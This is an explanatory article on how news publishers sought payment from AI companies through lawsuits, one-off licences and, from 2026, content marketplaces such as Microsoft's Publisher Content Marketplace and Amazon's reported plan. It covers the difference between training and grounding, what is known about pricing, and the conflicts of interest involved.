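# Publishers' 2026 turn toward marketplaces for selling content to AI companies

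## How did publishers deal with AI companies before the marketplaces?

A content marketplace for AI is a platform where many publishers offer articles on stated terms and many AI companies can license them without negotiating with each publisher. Microsoft announced one in February 2026, and news outlets reported that Amazon was building another. The dispute behind these platforms goes back to November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and publishers began to ask whether AI companies had built such products from their journalism, and who would pay for it. From 2023 to 2025, publishers who wanted payment mostly sued AI companies or signed one-off deals, which are licences that a single publisher negotiates privately with a single AI company. Some publishers did both, but most did not sue or sign a deal.

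### How an article gets into an AI product

AI companies gather much of their text with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. Search engines have long used crawlers to build their indexes. A site's owner can post a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for the file, states that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler's operator can therefore ignore the file and still get the page. Publishers usually call such copying scraping, especially when the company has no licence.

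Suppose a regional newspaper reports that the city will close a bridge for repairs from June to September. That article can enter an AI product in two ways.

One is training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters before anyone uses it. The U.S. Copyright Office describes the steps in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). A crawler downloads the bridge article along with many other pages. Engineers filter out low-quality documents, remove clutter such as "next" buttons (and sometimes the author's name), and merge what remains with other collections. The parameters start as random numbers. The training software repeatedly compares the model's output with the real examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the output closer. The company can then run the model without the article. The model usually holds only faint statistical traces of any one text,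 though it can memorize some passages word for word. Meta pointed the Office to a study that put the memorized share for one model at about one percent. The Office replied that one percent may not be trivial when the training collection holds more than 200 million documents.

The other route is grounding, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. A model's training data doesn't cover events after its training ended, so the system runs a web search and gives the model the text of the best results along with the question. The model then uses that text to write its answer. In an example from the Copyright Office, Anthropic's assistant Claude can answer which show won the main drama award at the 2024 Emmys by querying a search engine, pulling the full text of articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and replying from those. Some companies instead copy articles into their own database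 beforehand and search that. The Office concluded that both methods involve making copies.

The two routes can have separate crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect text for training and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search answers, and a site can block the first while allowing the second. A site that blocks OAI-SearchBot can appear in those answers only as a bare link. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when a user's question calls for it, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to it because a person started the request. The newspaper can therefore use robots.txt to ask OpenAI to keep the bridge article out of training, but it has much less control over whether ChatGPT fetches the article to answer a user's question.

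The difference matters a good deal for payment. AI companies use the article once for training, or a handful of times, since they train models in several rounds and then train new ones. With grounding, the system can use it for every question. If ten thousand drivers ask about the bridge in July, the system may use the article ten thousand times. A single payment therefore works tolerably well for training but badly for grounding.

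The two uses also leave publishers with different bargaining positions. AI companies scraped large quantities of old articles for training before most publishers understood what was happening, and publishers cannot take those copies back. They have more leverage over future articles, because no AI company has those yet. *Journalism Zero* (2025), a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism based on 34 interviews with people in news and technology, compares AI companies with Meta, which blocked news in Australia in 2021. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of public affairs, could argue then that the company neither took nor asked for publishers' content. A company that advertises up-to-the-minute answers cannot easily make the same argument.

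### The old exchange with search engines

Publishers had tolerated crawlers for years because search engines sent them readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. Google, for example, copied pages to index them and then directed people to the publishers' sites. Search engines paid hardly anything for the copying, and few publishers minded as long as the readers came.

An AI answer weakens that exchange because it often contains what the reader would have clicked for. By May 2025, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, many publishers were seeing sharp falls in visits from traditional search engines, while ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity supplied a negligible share of news traffic. The Tow Center also cites a finding by TollBit, a company that runs a marketplace between publishers and AI firms, that AI search bots sent 95.7 percent fewer click-throughs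 than ordinary Google search. TollBit has a commercial interest in this finding, so its number deserves some caution, but traffic data from other firms show the same trend. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 80 percent of consumers relied on AI summaries or search previews, without clicking further, at least 40 percent of the time.

Google's own summaries, called AI Overviews, worried publishers most, because very few publishers can do without visitors from Google the way they can do without those from Perplexity. Digiday's *Here are the biggest moments in AI for publishers in 2025* (2025) put the summaries first among the year's events and reported that they had reduced search traffic.

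### Suing

On 27 December 2023 The New York Times became the first large American news organization to sue OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, filing in federal court in Manhattan. The Times said the companies had used millions of its articles to train chatbots that now compete with it, according to its own account, carried by Editor & Publisher as *The New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft*. It alleged billions of dollars in damages but did not name an exact sum, Fortune (2023) reported.

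Most of these cases turn on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. A judge weighs four factors, with no set formula: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on the work's market or value. The defendant has to prove that the use was fair. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that training serves to identify patterns of language across a large body of text, not to reproduce anyone's expression. The Times answered that the resulting tools produce close and sometimes verbatim summaries, which readers use in place of the originals. The Office said that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", meaning that the use has a new purpose, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025).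 This helps the AI company on the first factor but leaves the others open. Under the fourth, the Office also considers lost licensing opportunities, so every licence an AI company buys is some evidence that a market for licences exists and that unlicensed copying damages it.

Other publishers followed the Times. Nine regional newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2024, two subsidiaries of News Corp, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity. They objected to grounding as much as training, and accused the company of copying their articles wholesale into the index it draws its answers from. Advance Local and other publishers sued the AI company Cohere in February 2025. In September, Penske Media became the first major US publisher to sue Google over AI summaries, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major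 deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (2025). In December, the Times and the Chicago Tribune each sued Perplexity. As of June 2026, Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) listed around a dozen claims against OpenAI and around six against Perplexity.

A victory in one of these cases could help every publisher, including those that never sued, but winning takes years. The New York Times Company's *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities*, a note to its annual accounts, shows how slowly the first case moved. OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court early in 2024 to throw out parts of the suit. In March 2025 the court dismissed the unfair-competition claim and some others but let the main copyright claims proceed. A week later, a judicial panel merged the case with similar ones. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported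 that in March 2026 a magistrate judge was still deciding what evidence OpenAI must hand over, including 88 million logs of its models' output. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists court papers from as late as October 2026.

Litigation is also expensive. The Times's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, put the company's AI legal fees at $20 million over two and a half years in an interview with Axios (*NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity*, 2026). The company's filings show a higher total of $28.3 million, made up of $10.8 million for 2024 and $13.3 million for 2025 (The New York Times Company, *Form 8-K*, 2026) and $4.2 million for the first quarter of 2026 (The New York Times Company, 2026). The 2025 bill was about half a percent of the company's $2.82 billion revenue that year, but it would have been more than a quarter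 of revenue for a newspaper group bringing in $50 million.

### Signing one-off deals

The deals began before the Times sued. In July 2023 the Associated Press gave OpenAI access to part of its archive, and that December OpenAI signed a three-year agreement with Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider. More deals followed quickly in 2024. In the usual arrangement, according to Digiday's *2024 in review* (2024), publishers let the AI company train on their articles, often including paywalled ones, and the company credits them when its answers use their material. Many publishers also got access to the AI company's technology.

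The parties seldom disclose the price, so the known figures come from reporters' sources. The largest from this period is for News Corp's May 2024 agreement with OpenAI, which The Wall Street Journal, a News Corp paper, valued at more than $250 million over five years. That figure includes credits for OpenAI's technology, according to The Japan Times (2024). The agreement lets OpenAI use new and archived articles to train its models and answer users' questions, according to an Associated Press report on Middle Tennessee State University's website.

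Axel Springer's deal was worth at least $25 million to $30 million over three years, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Under a May 2025 agreement, Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year in cash, according to the same article. Amazon may train its models on the Times's articles, recipes and sports coverage, and may show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its voice assistant Alexa. The annual payment is nearly one percent of the Times's 2024 revenue and more than the company spent on AI lawsuits in 2025.

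Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reported that the deal was the New York Times's first licence with an AI company and came while its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft was still running. Columbia Journalism Review observed that publishers sometimes sue one company and sign with another. The Times's suit and its deal were consistent, because it held throughout that AI companies should pay, and Amazon was paying.

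Some of the 2025 agreements focused more on grounding than on training. The Washington Post's April deal with OpenAI lets ChatGPT answer questions with summaries, quotations and links, and Digiday noted that the announcement did not mention training. Google's first such deal, with the Associated Press, brought current news into its Gemini chatbot. The French company Mistral gave its assistant access to the 2,300 stories that Agence France-Presse produces each day. Publishers still sold training rights, though. Amazon bought them from the Times, and Meta signed with seven publishers in December 2025, intending to put their content into its Llama model.

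The publishing executives whom the Tow Center for Digital Journalism interviewed in 2024 broadly agreed that the early deals set a useful precedent by establishing that journalism has a price. Their views on signing one ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money". By May 2025, several dozen publishers had licences with OpenAI or revenue-sharing agreements with Perplexity, but most news organizations had no deal to consider and were, the Tow Center found, "stuck watching from the sidelines". Part of the reason is probably the labour of negotiation. Five hundred publishers and ten AI companies, for example, could need five thousand separate negotiations, and no AI company will negotiate individually for a small-town weekly's archive.

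Outsiders also could not learn much from existing deals, because their structure varied with the product and its intended use, some fees were paid partly in credits, and most terms were secret. A publisher who knew that News Corp had received about $50 million a year still did not know what one article or answer was worth. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the media writer Kari McMahon argued that publishers' "knee-jerk" deals could make industry-wide standards harder to reach.

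The deals also expire, and publishers knew from experience that they might not be renewed. Google in 2020 and Facebook in 2021 each promised $1 billion for journalism over three years, but in 2022 Facebook declined to renew the licences for its news tab.

A flat fee pays a publisher the same amount even if the number of questions ChatGPT answers from its articles doubles in the third year of a five-year deal. The publisher can budget for the money and keeps it even if the chatbot's users lose interest in news. But it earns no more as AI answers replace visits to its site, which is when it needs the income.

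A few companies tried to address these problems before 2026. The start-up ProRata offered publishers half the revenue from its AI search engine, Gist.ai, and had signed up more than 500 of them by June 2025, far more than any of the large AI companies. But publishers would earn little from the arrangement if Gist.ai did. In November 2025 the magazine publisher People Inc., which already had a lump-sum deal with OpenAI, agreed to a deal in which Microsoft would pay for its content by use. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, called the OpenAI deal "all you can eat" and the Microsoft one "a la carte", and said he was happy with either as long as the AI company paid.

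## What was reported in February 2026?

On 3 February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace where AI companies, including Microsoft itself, could buy content from publishers. Several American publishers, including People Inc., had helped design it over the preceding months. Named executives discussed the product, which was already being tested. Within a week, The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that Amazon was planning a marketplace as well. Amazon had not publicly confirmed this by early December 2026. By the end of February, The Wall Street Journal and Digiday were describing marketplaces as the next stage in publishers' dealings with AI companies.

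### Microsoft's announcement, 3 February

Tim Frank, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, introduced the Publisher Content Marketplace (PCM) in the blog post *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026). Publishers would set their terms, and AI companies would license articles for grounding and pay according to the value delivered. Frank wrote that the design should avoid "pairwise agreements between every publisher and every AI builder and agent".

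News of the project had come out in September 2025, after an invitation-only summit for publishers in Monaco, according to Windows Central. The post named the partners: the Associated Press, Business Insider, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, People Inc., USA Today Co. and Vox Media, "among others". Publishers Weekly noted that none of them publishes books.

The list of buyers was much shorter. Microsoft had tested the marketplace with its own assistant, Copilot, and was "beginning to onboard" outside buyers, of which it named only Yahoo. Yahoo had launched an AI search engine called Scout in January, built with Microsoft's grounding service, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Yahoo was also selling its own articles in the marketplace. The marketplace was meant to match many publishers with many AI companies, but in February the pilot had only two known buyers, Microsoft itself and a customer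 of Microsoft's technology.

Frank also wrote that in Microsoft's tests, "premium content" improved Copilot's answers. He gave no figures, and Microsoft stood to benefit from the result.

### Amazon's reported plan, 9 to 12 February

Catherine Perloff and Erin Woo of The Information first reported on 9 February that Amazon had indicated to publishing executives that it was planning a marketplace where publishers could sell content to companies with AI products. They cited two people who had spoken with Amazon about the project.

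Reuters relayed The Information's story the same evening in *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace, The Information reports* (Babu, 2026). According to The Information, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power, had circulated slides that mentioned a content marketplace, ahead of a conference the next day. The slides grouped the marketplace with other products that publishers could use in their own businesses. These were Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models from Anthropic and other developers, and Quick Suite, a set of AI tools for office work. Reuters added only a reply from an Amazon spokesperson, who had "nothing specific to share on this subject at this time".

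Publishers Weekly told its readers to expect an announcement that week. The obvious occasion was the AWS symposium for publishers in New York on 10 February. One attendee told Digiday that they had expected to hear more about the marketplace there, but Amazon announced nothing.

Jessica Davies wrote that account in Digiday's briefing of 12 February, the first of the February articles to report what publishers thought of the news. The attendee and the person who explained how Yahoo paid for articles in Microsoft's marketplace were anonymous, but the people who gave opinions were named. Mark Howard, chief operating officer of Time, welcomed Amazon because publishers needed more ways to sell to AI companies. Scott Messer, who runs the consultancy Messer Media, said Amazon would bring "a heavyweight into the ring" but would do little about publishers losing readers to AI answers. David Buttle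 of the consultancy DJB Strategies wanted several competing marketplaces because he feared what Microsoft might do as a gatekeeper.

All three were reacting to a plan whose terms nobody outside Amazon had described publicly. Davies wrote that details "remain scarce". Nobody had reported who would set prices or what share Amazon would keep, and no AI company had said it would buy.

### The Wall Street Journal's article, 16 February

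Alexandra Bruell's *Marketplaces Are the Next Frontier in Publisher Deals With AI Companies*, in The Wall Street Journal on 16 February, did the most to present these developments as a general shift. Bruell called the new marketplaces "a significant evolution" in relations between publishers and AI companies. She also reported, from an interview with Frank, that Microsoft's pilot had eight publishers and that the company had spent more than $10 million on it, including payments to publishers. Microsoft might later take a fee for coordinating the deals.

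Bruell cited "people familiar with the matter" who said that Amazon was building a marketplace. They may have been the same two people who had talked to The Information, so it is unclear how much independent support they gave the earlier story. Amazon again declined to discuss its plans, saying only that it had "long-lasting, innovative relationships with publishers". But it didn't deny the report to either news organization, and two sources seem unlikely to have invented something as specific as the slides. Amazon probably did have a plan in February, though it is unclear how far the plan had progressed.

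Bruell described publishers as pursuing "a mix of litigation and licensing deals", and wrote that marketplaces might help where those deals fell short. Small publishers struggled to get large payments, while large ones wanted to be paid across the growing number of products that use their articles. Howard, whose magazine already had a licence with OpenAI, told her that one-off deals "are always going to be desirable, they're just not readily available". On that view, publishers turn to a marketplace when no AI company offers them a deal of their own.

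The list of publishers in Microsoft's pilot only partly fits this reading. At least four of the seven that Microsoft named, the Associated Press, Condé Nast, People Inc. and Business Insider (through its owner, Axel Springer), already had one-off deals, so they were adding a marketplace to existing income. Microsoft named none of the small publishers without such deals, who had the most to gain from Howard's argument.

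A stronger version of the claim spread through summaries. *Inside the AI content marketplace boom*, a digest of the Journal article in the Louisiana paper Business Report, said media companies were "increasingly turning to" marketplaces "rather than relying solely on" one-off deals or litigation. That wording is the digest's, and "solely" means it does not rule out either. The digest also said the marketplaces sell journalism to train AI tools. Bruell wrote about chatbots and other tools that use articles to respond to queries, and Microsoft's announcement mentioned only grounding. A publisher who read only the digest could have concluded that the marketplaces would settle the old dispute over training, which neither Bruell nor Microsoft had suggested. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Look to Bridge AI and Publishing Worlds* stayed closer to the original.

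The Journal had an interest in the subject, which its article disclosed. The newspaper belongs to Dow Jones, a unit of News Corp. Dow Jones also owns Factiva, a news database that sells rights to use articles in AI tools. Bruell listed Factiva in her opening sentence, with Microsoft and Amazon, among the companies "planting their flags". She also quoted Dow Jones's chief executive, Almar Latour, and Factiva's general manager, Emma O'Brian, on the promise of the business. News Corp also has a deal with OpenAI, and two of its subsidiaries are suing Perplexity. None of this makes the reporting wrong, and PYMNTS and others repeated it without objection, but part of the evidence for a new industry was the Journal's own sister company. News Corp was also an example of the mix that Bruell described, since it was suing, licensing and selling through an intermediary at the same time.

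### Why a cloud company would want such a market

Digiday covered the marketplaces again around 27 February in *The case for and against publisher content marketplaces*, reporting that Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain cloud computing business from them. Both companies rent servers and AI models to other businesses, and licensed articles could attract more of those customers. "This is becoming a cloud fight," said a publishing executive who asked not to be named.

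Suppose a delivery company uses Bedrock to build an assistant that plans its drivers' routes. The assistant needs current news, such as the article reporting that the bridge closes in June. If the company can license the regional newspaper through the same AWS account, it has less reason to build the assistant with Microsoft or Google. Amazon then charges for running a model on its servers each time a driver asks a question, so it can profit from the newspaper's article without taking a share of what the newspaper earns.

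The Information reported on 17 February that Amazon, Google and Microsoft receive a cut when their cloud customers buy Anthropic's AI, and that Anthropic could share up to $6.4 billion with them in 2027. A commission on newspaper articles would be small by comparison.

Amazon's behaviour in another market supports the same conclusion. AWS already runs AWS Marketplace, a shop for business software and services. In October 2026 it cut its listing fee for some consulting services from 2.5 percent to 0.5 percent, according to *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In 'Game-Changer' Channel Move* (Haranas, 2026). Jay Modh, who heads a firm that sells there, expected AWS to earn the money back through "platform consumption", meaning customers would use its cloud more. Selling software differs from selling journalism, but the case shows that AWS will accept a very small commission on sales that bring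 its cloud more business.

A large catalogue of licensed articles could attract developers to a cloud service even if those developers bought few articles, so a marketplace could benefit its operator and still pay publishers very little. Messer told Digiday that every publisher favoured marketplaces, but that the marketplaces "mean nothing until there's real revenue".

The anonymous executive said that two of the three largest cloud businesses "now have a plan to pay for content". The evidence supported this for Microsoft, which was buying content for Copilot, but not for Amazon. In the plan The Information described, Amazon was the intermediary and the buyers were companies offering AI products. Amazon might also buy content for its own products, but no one had reported that it would.

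The cloud argument also explains Amazon better than Microsoft. Amazon's slides came from its cloud division and listed the marketplace among cloud products. Frank's job at Microsoft was in "AI monetization", and the company published his post on its advertising website. In another article, Digiday reported that many observers thought Microsoft was trying not to repeat its defeat by Google in search. Brian Wieser, who heads the advisory firm Madison and Wall, added that advertising pays for search, so a company that wants to compete there needs good relations with the media. Microsoft may well have both motives, since Yahoo's use of Microsoft's grounding service is the kind of sale that fits the cloud argument.

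Messer had a more hopeful, if speculative, idea about Amazon, which he put to Digiday in the 12 February briefing. AWS's contracts already forbid customers to run piracy sites such as the Pirate Bay on its servers. Amazon could extend that rule to AI companies that use articles without permission. The threat of losing their servers would give those companies a strong reason to buy licences, and no newspaper can make a threat that large. But AWS would be threatening some of its best customers. The Information reported that Anthropic alone expected, on its most optimistic forecasts, to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $80 billion through 2029. Amazon would also have to decide which uses infringe copyright while the courts were still arguing over it. It seems unlikely to take that risk.

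### Amazon after February

Journalists' wording about Amazon grew firmer between 9 February and the end of the month, although the company said nothing new in that time. On 9 February, The Information reported that Amazon was "planning to launch" a marketplace. Three days later, Digiday wrote in a briefing headline that Amazon and Microsoft "build AI marketplaces", and by the end of the month it wrote that both had "stepped into the fray".

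No launch had come to light by early December 2026, ten months after the first report. Amazon's closest release was a feature that lets website owners charge AI bots for each request, which AWS (2026) announced on 15 June. The feature works on a publisher's own site and does not gather many publishers' articles into one catalogue for AI companies to choose from. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* surveyed the companies that stand between publishers and AI developers, and its examples of large technology firms were Microsoft and Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. In October, the media writer Pete Pachal wrote in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (2026) that the AI industry had been "mostly uninterested" in building a marketplace where it could buy content at a fair price.

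AWS's yearly conference, re:Invent, was another natural occasion at the start of December. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, led with a new chip, an AI model and changes to Bedrock and to AWS's portal for business partners. There was marketplace news that week, but it was about AI agents buying software on the existing AWS Marketplace, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*.

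Amazon may have dropped the plan, or it may be testing a marketplace privately, as Microsoft did for months before its own announcement.

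## How does Microsoft's marketplace work?

The executives in charge of Microsoft's PCM have described it in a blog post and several interviews, so it is easier to examine than Amazon's plan. They have explained the general design fairly well but said much less about contracts, prices and how Microsoft measures the use of an article.

At the Monaco summit in September 2025, Microsoft pitched PCM to publishers with a slide that read "You deserve to be paid on the quality of your IP", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft reportedly plans AI content marketplace for select publishers*. The pilot had no confirmed launch date then. Digiday's *Turning scraped content into paid assets* later reported that the pilot began six months before February 2026, around August 2025, so Microsoft may already have been working with a few publishers when it made the pitch.

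That autumn, publishers began to confirm that they had joined. People Inc. told its investors on 4 November, about a week after Gannett (now USA Today Co.) told its own, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*. The Associated Press also signed. Its chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, called the marketplace "very early days and experimental" in Digiday's *Associated Press deal cements Microsoft's quiet rise in AI licensing*. She wanted the agency to take part so that it could object when it needed to.

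Microsoft named seven publishers in February, while Bruell counted eight. The eighth may be Yahoo, which both sells and buys, but this is a guess.

### One article's path through the marketplace

To sell through PCM, the regional newspaper that reported the bridge closure would first have to sign a contract. In the pilot, Microsoft negotiated separately with each publisher, work the marketplace is supposed to remove. Nikhil Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, said in Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace* that he expected later publishers to get a standard contract, perhaps one they could accept with a click. Microsoft had not finished writing that contract when he spoke, around the time of the February launch, and he did not describe its terms.

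Kolar's model was MSN, Microsoft's news portal. MSN once negotiated every contract with the publishers whose articles it carries, then switched to click-to-sign and now has 18,000 brands. In August 2026, however, sources told the trade publication Press Gazette that MSN was dropping publishers without notice (Brooker, 2026, *MSN removes publishers from platform without notice*). PCM's contract may treat publishers better, but a small newspaper that accepts standard terms with a click has little chance to negotiate a notice period, so it would need to check for one before signing.

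The newspaper then delivers its articles, but it may not own everything in them. The photograph of the bridge, for example, might belong to a picture agency. Kolar said publishers in the pilot had to clean up such material before Microsoft could offer the rest for licensing. Microsoft has not explained how quickly a new or corrected article reaches buyers. If the city postpones the closure from June to July, an assistant using the old version will send drivers the wrong way.

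Microsoft's post promises that publishers "define licensing and usage terms", and Frank told Bruell that publishers should eventually set their own prices, which could depend on an article's age or type. However, Kolar told Digiday that Microsoft was still experimenting with pricing and had started from the principle of "pay for demonstrated value", under which a buyer might pay little for a sports score and much more for a source it cannot replace. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the publisher sets the price, the article's value to the buyer affects only whether the buyer takes it, but if that value determines the payment, someone other than the publisher has to measure it. The publisher might set a rate while Microsoft counts the uses that qualify for it, but Microsoft has not explained how it would combine the two approaches.

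An AI company now has to find the article. That company could be the delivery firm with the route-planning assistant, because Kolar wants PCM to serve anyone who builds an AI agent, including developers who do not use Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft has not explained whether the firm would pick the newspaper from a catalogue or request everything about road closures in the region. It also has not said whether the newspaper could refuse a particular buyer.

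The firm might also have no reason to buy. PCM is meant for information that people cannot easily get free online, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026). That includes map data, product catalogues and health information as well as news. If the newspaper puts the bridge article outside its paywall, or the city posts the dates on its website, the assistant can get the answer without a licence. PCM therefore suits a newspaper with a paywall or a specialized archive better than one that relies on free articles and advertising.

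If the firm licenses the article, its assistant can base its answers to drivers on the text. Microsoft tested this with the consumer and workplace versions of Copilot. Microsoft has not explained how the software chooses between a licensed article and a free page with the same facts, or whether price affects that choice.

Microsoft then reports the use to the newspaper. Kolar said this reporting was already working in the pilot, and that publishers wanted to know how AI products used their content as well as to be paid. From such a report, the newspaper could learn that drivers ask about roadworks far more often than about council meetings. Microsoft has not published a sample, so it is unclear whether publishers see individual questions, totals by article or only totals by month. It also has not explained how a publisher could check the count, including when the buyer is Microsoft's own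 Copilot and Microsoft both keeps the record and owes the money.

Finally, the newspaper gets paid. The post says publishers "will be paid on delivered value", while Axios described payment for citations, and these can lead to different payments. For example, Copilot might read both the newspaper's article and the city's notice, use the article to confirm the dates, and cite only the notice. If only citations counted, the newspaper would earn nothing even though its article contributed to the answer. Microsoft has published neither the payment formula nor a payment schedule.

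Kolar described a "bring-your-own-license" option for large publishers, in which a publisher that has already agreed on a price with an AI company uses PCM only to deliver the content and receive reports. The marketplace could therefore add many publishers and articles without making any new sales.

### Grounding and training

Like the Business Report digest, Jackson (2025) suggested that buyers could train models on the content they license. Jackson wrote in *Microsoft to Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Companies* in September 2025 that publishers would license their work "for the training of Microsoft's Copilot assistant".

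According to Microsoft's post, AI builders license content only "for specific grounding scenarios". Confusion about whether these licenses cover training probably arose because most earlier deals between publishers and AI companies included training rights.

A licence that a publisher brings from outside may include training, as many of OpenAI's do. Kolar said PCM could deliver "any license that you have negotiated outside the marketplace", so articles could in principle pass through PCM into a training collection, although the publisher would have sold that right elsewhere. A company that licenses the bridge article for grounding could also keep a copy and train on it later unless the contract forbids this. Microsoft has not said publicly whether the contract does.

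### What Microsoft spends and what it may charge

The only public figure for the money in PCM is the investment of more than $10 million that Frank disclosed in February. It includes costs besides payments to publishers, which Frank did not itemize. If the eight publishers had received exactly $10 million between them, the average would have been $1.25 million. That is less than half a percent of People Inc.'s digital revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone, which was $269 million, according to Digiday. The actual payments may be smaller, since some of the money went to other costs, or larger, since Frank gave only a minimum and expected the total to rise.

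In April Frank gave more detail about Microsoft's fee, telling Axios that the company would charge a low technology fee for access and take no cut of transactions. He expected a "very high-volume marketplace", in which a low fee could still bring in a lot of money.

For a small newspaper, the type of fee matters as much as its size, because it would pay a commission only when it sells something but might have to pay an access fee before any AI company has used its articles. Frank gave no amount and did not say whether publishers, buyers or both would pay.

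### Yahoo's three roles

Yahoo, the first buyer outside Microsoft, wanted articles for its search engine Scout. According to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026), Scout uses Anthropic's Claude to write answers based on Yahoo's own data and articles and on open web pages that Microsoft's grounding service finds through Bing. Through PCM, Yahoo can add articles licensed from other publishers.

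The only account of the payments comes from a person familiar with Yahoo's role, who told Digiday anonymously that Yahoo pays on a CPM basis (a price per thousand units) and that publishers receive a share. In a made-up example, if the price were $5 per thousand uses and Scout used the bridge article in ten thousand answers, Yahoo would owe $50. With a 70 percent share, the newspaper would get $35. Nobody has reported the real price or share, or what Yahoo counts as a unit, which could be an answer, a citation or each article the software retrieves.

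The word "share" is also hard to reconcile with Frank's statement that Microsoft will not take a cut, because it suggests that publishers get only part of Yahoo's money. Microsoft may have been taking a cut in February and changed its plan by April. Or the source may have meant that publishers split the price when Scout uses articles from several of them in one answer. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and the difference could be worth a lot to publishers if the marketplace grows.

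Besides selling and buying in PCM, Yahoo depends on Microsoft for grounding, and it has relied on either Bing or Google for its search results since 2009, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Teams With Anthropic To Build AI Search Across Network*. Because of this long relationship, Yahoo's purchases are weak evidence that AI companies in general want what PCM sells. Purchases by a rival of Microsoft, or by a start-up with no other ties to the company, would be much stronger evidence. Still, Yahoo has nearly 250 million monthly users in the United States, and it could become a substantial customer if many of them use Scout.

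Yahoo is both a publisher and a buyer, which creates a conflict of interest. In March, AdExchanger (2026) asked whether Scout would favour links to Yahoo's own sites. PCM would add a financial reason to do so, because Yahoo presumably pays nothing when Scout answers from a Yahoo article but owes money when it uses someone else's. Yahoo's chief executive, Jim Lanzone, argued that answer engines cannot exist unless the publishers they draw on survive. That gives Yahoo a reason to support publishers in general, but only a weak reason to choose a paid source over its own for any one question.

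### Does licensed content improve Copilot's answers?

Kolar was more specific than Frank about how premium content helps Copilot, though he gave no figures either. He told Digiday that Microsoft saw "a marked improvement" in the success of users' sessions and in the number of clicks and citations. James Smith, co-founder of Human Native, a start-up Cloudflare had recently bought, told Digiday that he had seen similar results among his clients. Cloudflare, like Microsoft, gains if AI developers buy licensed content.

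The claim is plausible, especially for subjects where the best sources are behind paywalls, but some of the three measures are more informative than others. Citations should rise almost automatically when Microsoft gives Copilot more sources it is supposed to credit. More clicks may mean that readers found a source worth visiting, which would please publishers, or that the answer left out something they needed. Session success is closest to what a buyer cares about, but Kolar did not define it, so a session might count as successful because the user said so or because the user stopped asking.

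To check the claim, an outsider would need results from an experiment in which Microsoft randomly assigned similar questions to Copilot with or without the licensed articles. Microsoft would have to publish the number of sessions, the size of the improvement and its margin of error for each subject. Judges who don't know which version wrote each answer should also grade the answers for accuracy, since users can be satisfied with wrong answers.

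The choice of comparison version matters most, because almost any newspaper would improve a version with no news at all. A buyer needs to know how much licensed articles add to what the software can already find free on the web, and whether that gain is worth the price. The city's notice might do just as well for the bridge, but the newspaper might be the only source for an investigation into why the bridge needed repairs so soon after the last ones. Microsoft probably has some of this data already, since it has run experiments with Copilot and says it wants to pay by value.

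### Growth after the launch

Kolar said in February that Microsoft was talking to European publishers about joining and helping with the design, because contracts in Europe might need to differ. He said the main obstacle was the project's complexity, with publishers and buyers of every size working under different laws and in different languages. He planned to add a few publishers, then a few buyers, and adjust the marketplace each time.

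In April, Axios reported that the marketplace was expanding as "more publishers, brands and partners sign on", and that Microsoft was in talks with other AI platforms. Axios named none of the new participants. By early December 2026, no public list of them had appeared, nor had any public report of a second outside buyer, a European launch or publishers' earnings. PCM may have grown out of public view, as it did before February, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has become a working market or is still mainly a way for Microsoft to buy articles for Copilot.

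The clearest new deal came from Australia, but it is probably not part of the marketplace. On 3 July, AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft would pay Nine Entertainment an undisclosed sum for content from five news titles, including The Sydney Morning Herald, The Age and The Australian Financial Review. Copilot shows headlines, snippets and summaries and sends readers to Nine's sites for the full story. The agreement covers grounding, as PCM does, but executives from both companies described it as an agreement between Nine and Microsoft for use in Copilot, and none mentioned PCM, other buyers or payment by use.

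Microsoft had already made one-off deals for Copilot with Reuters, Axel Springer and others, according to The Decoder. Nine's agreement looks like another, signed five months after Frank wrote that the industry should avoid negotiating publisher by publisher. Microsoft could still deliver Nine's articles through PCM under the bring-your-own-license option, but neither company has said that it does.

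## How can AI use of an article be priced?

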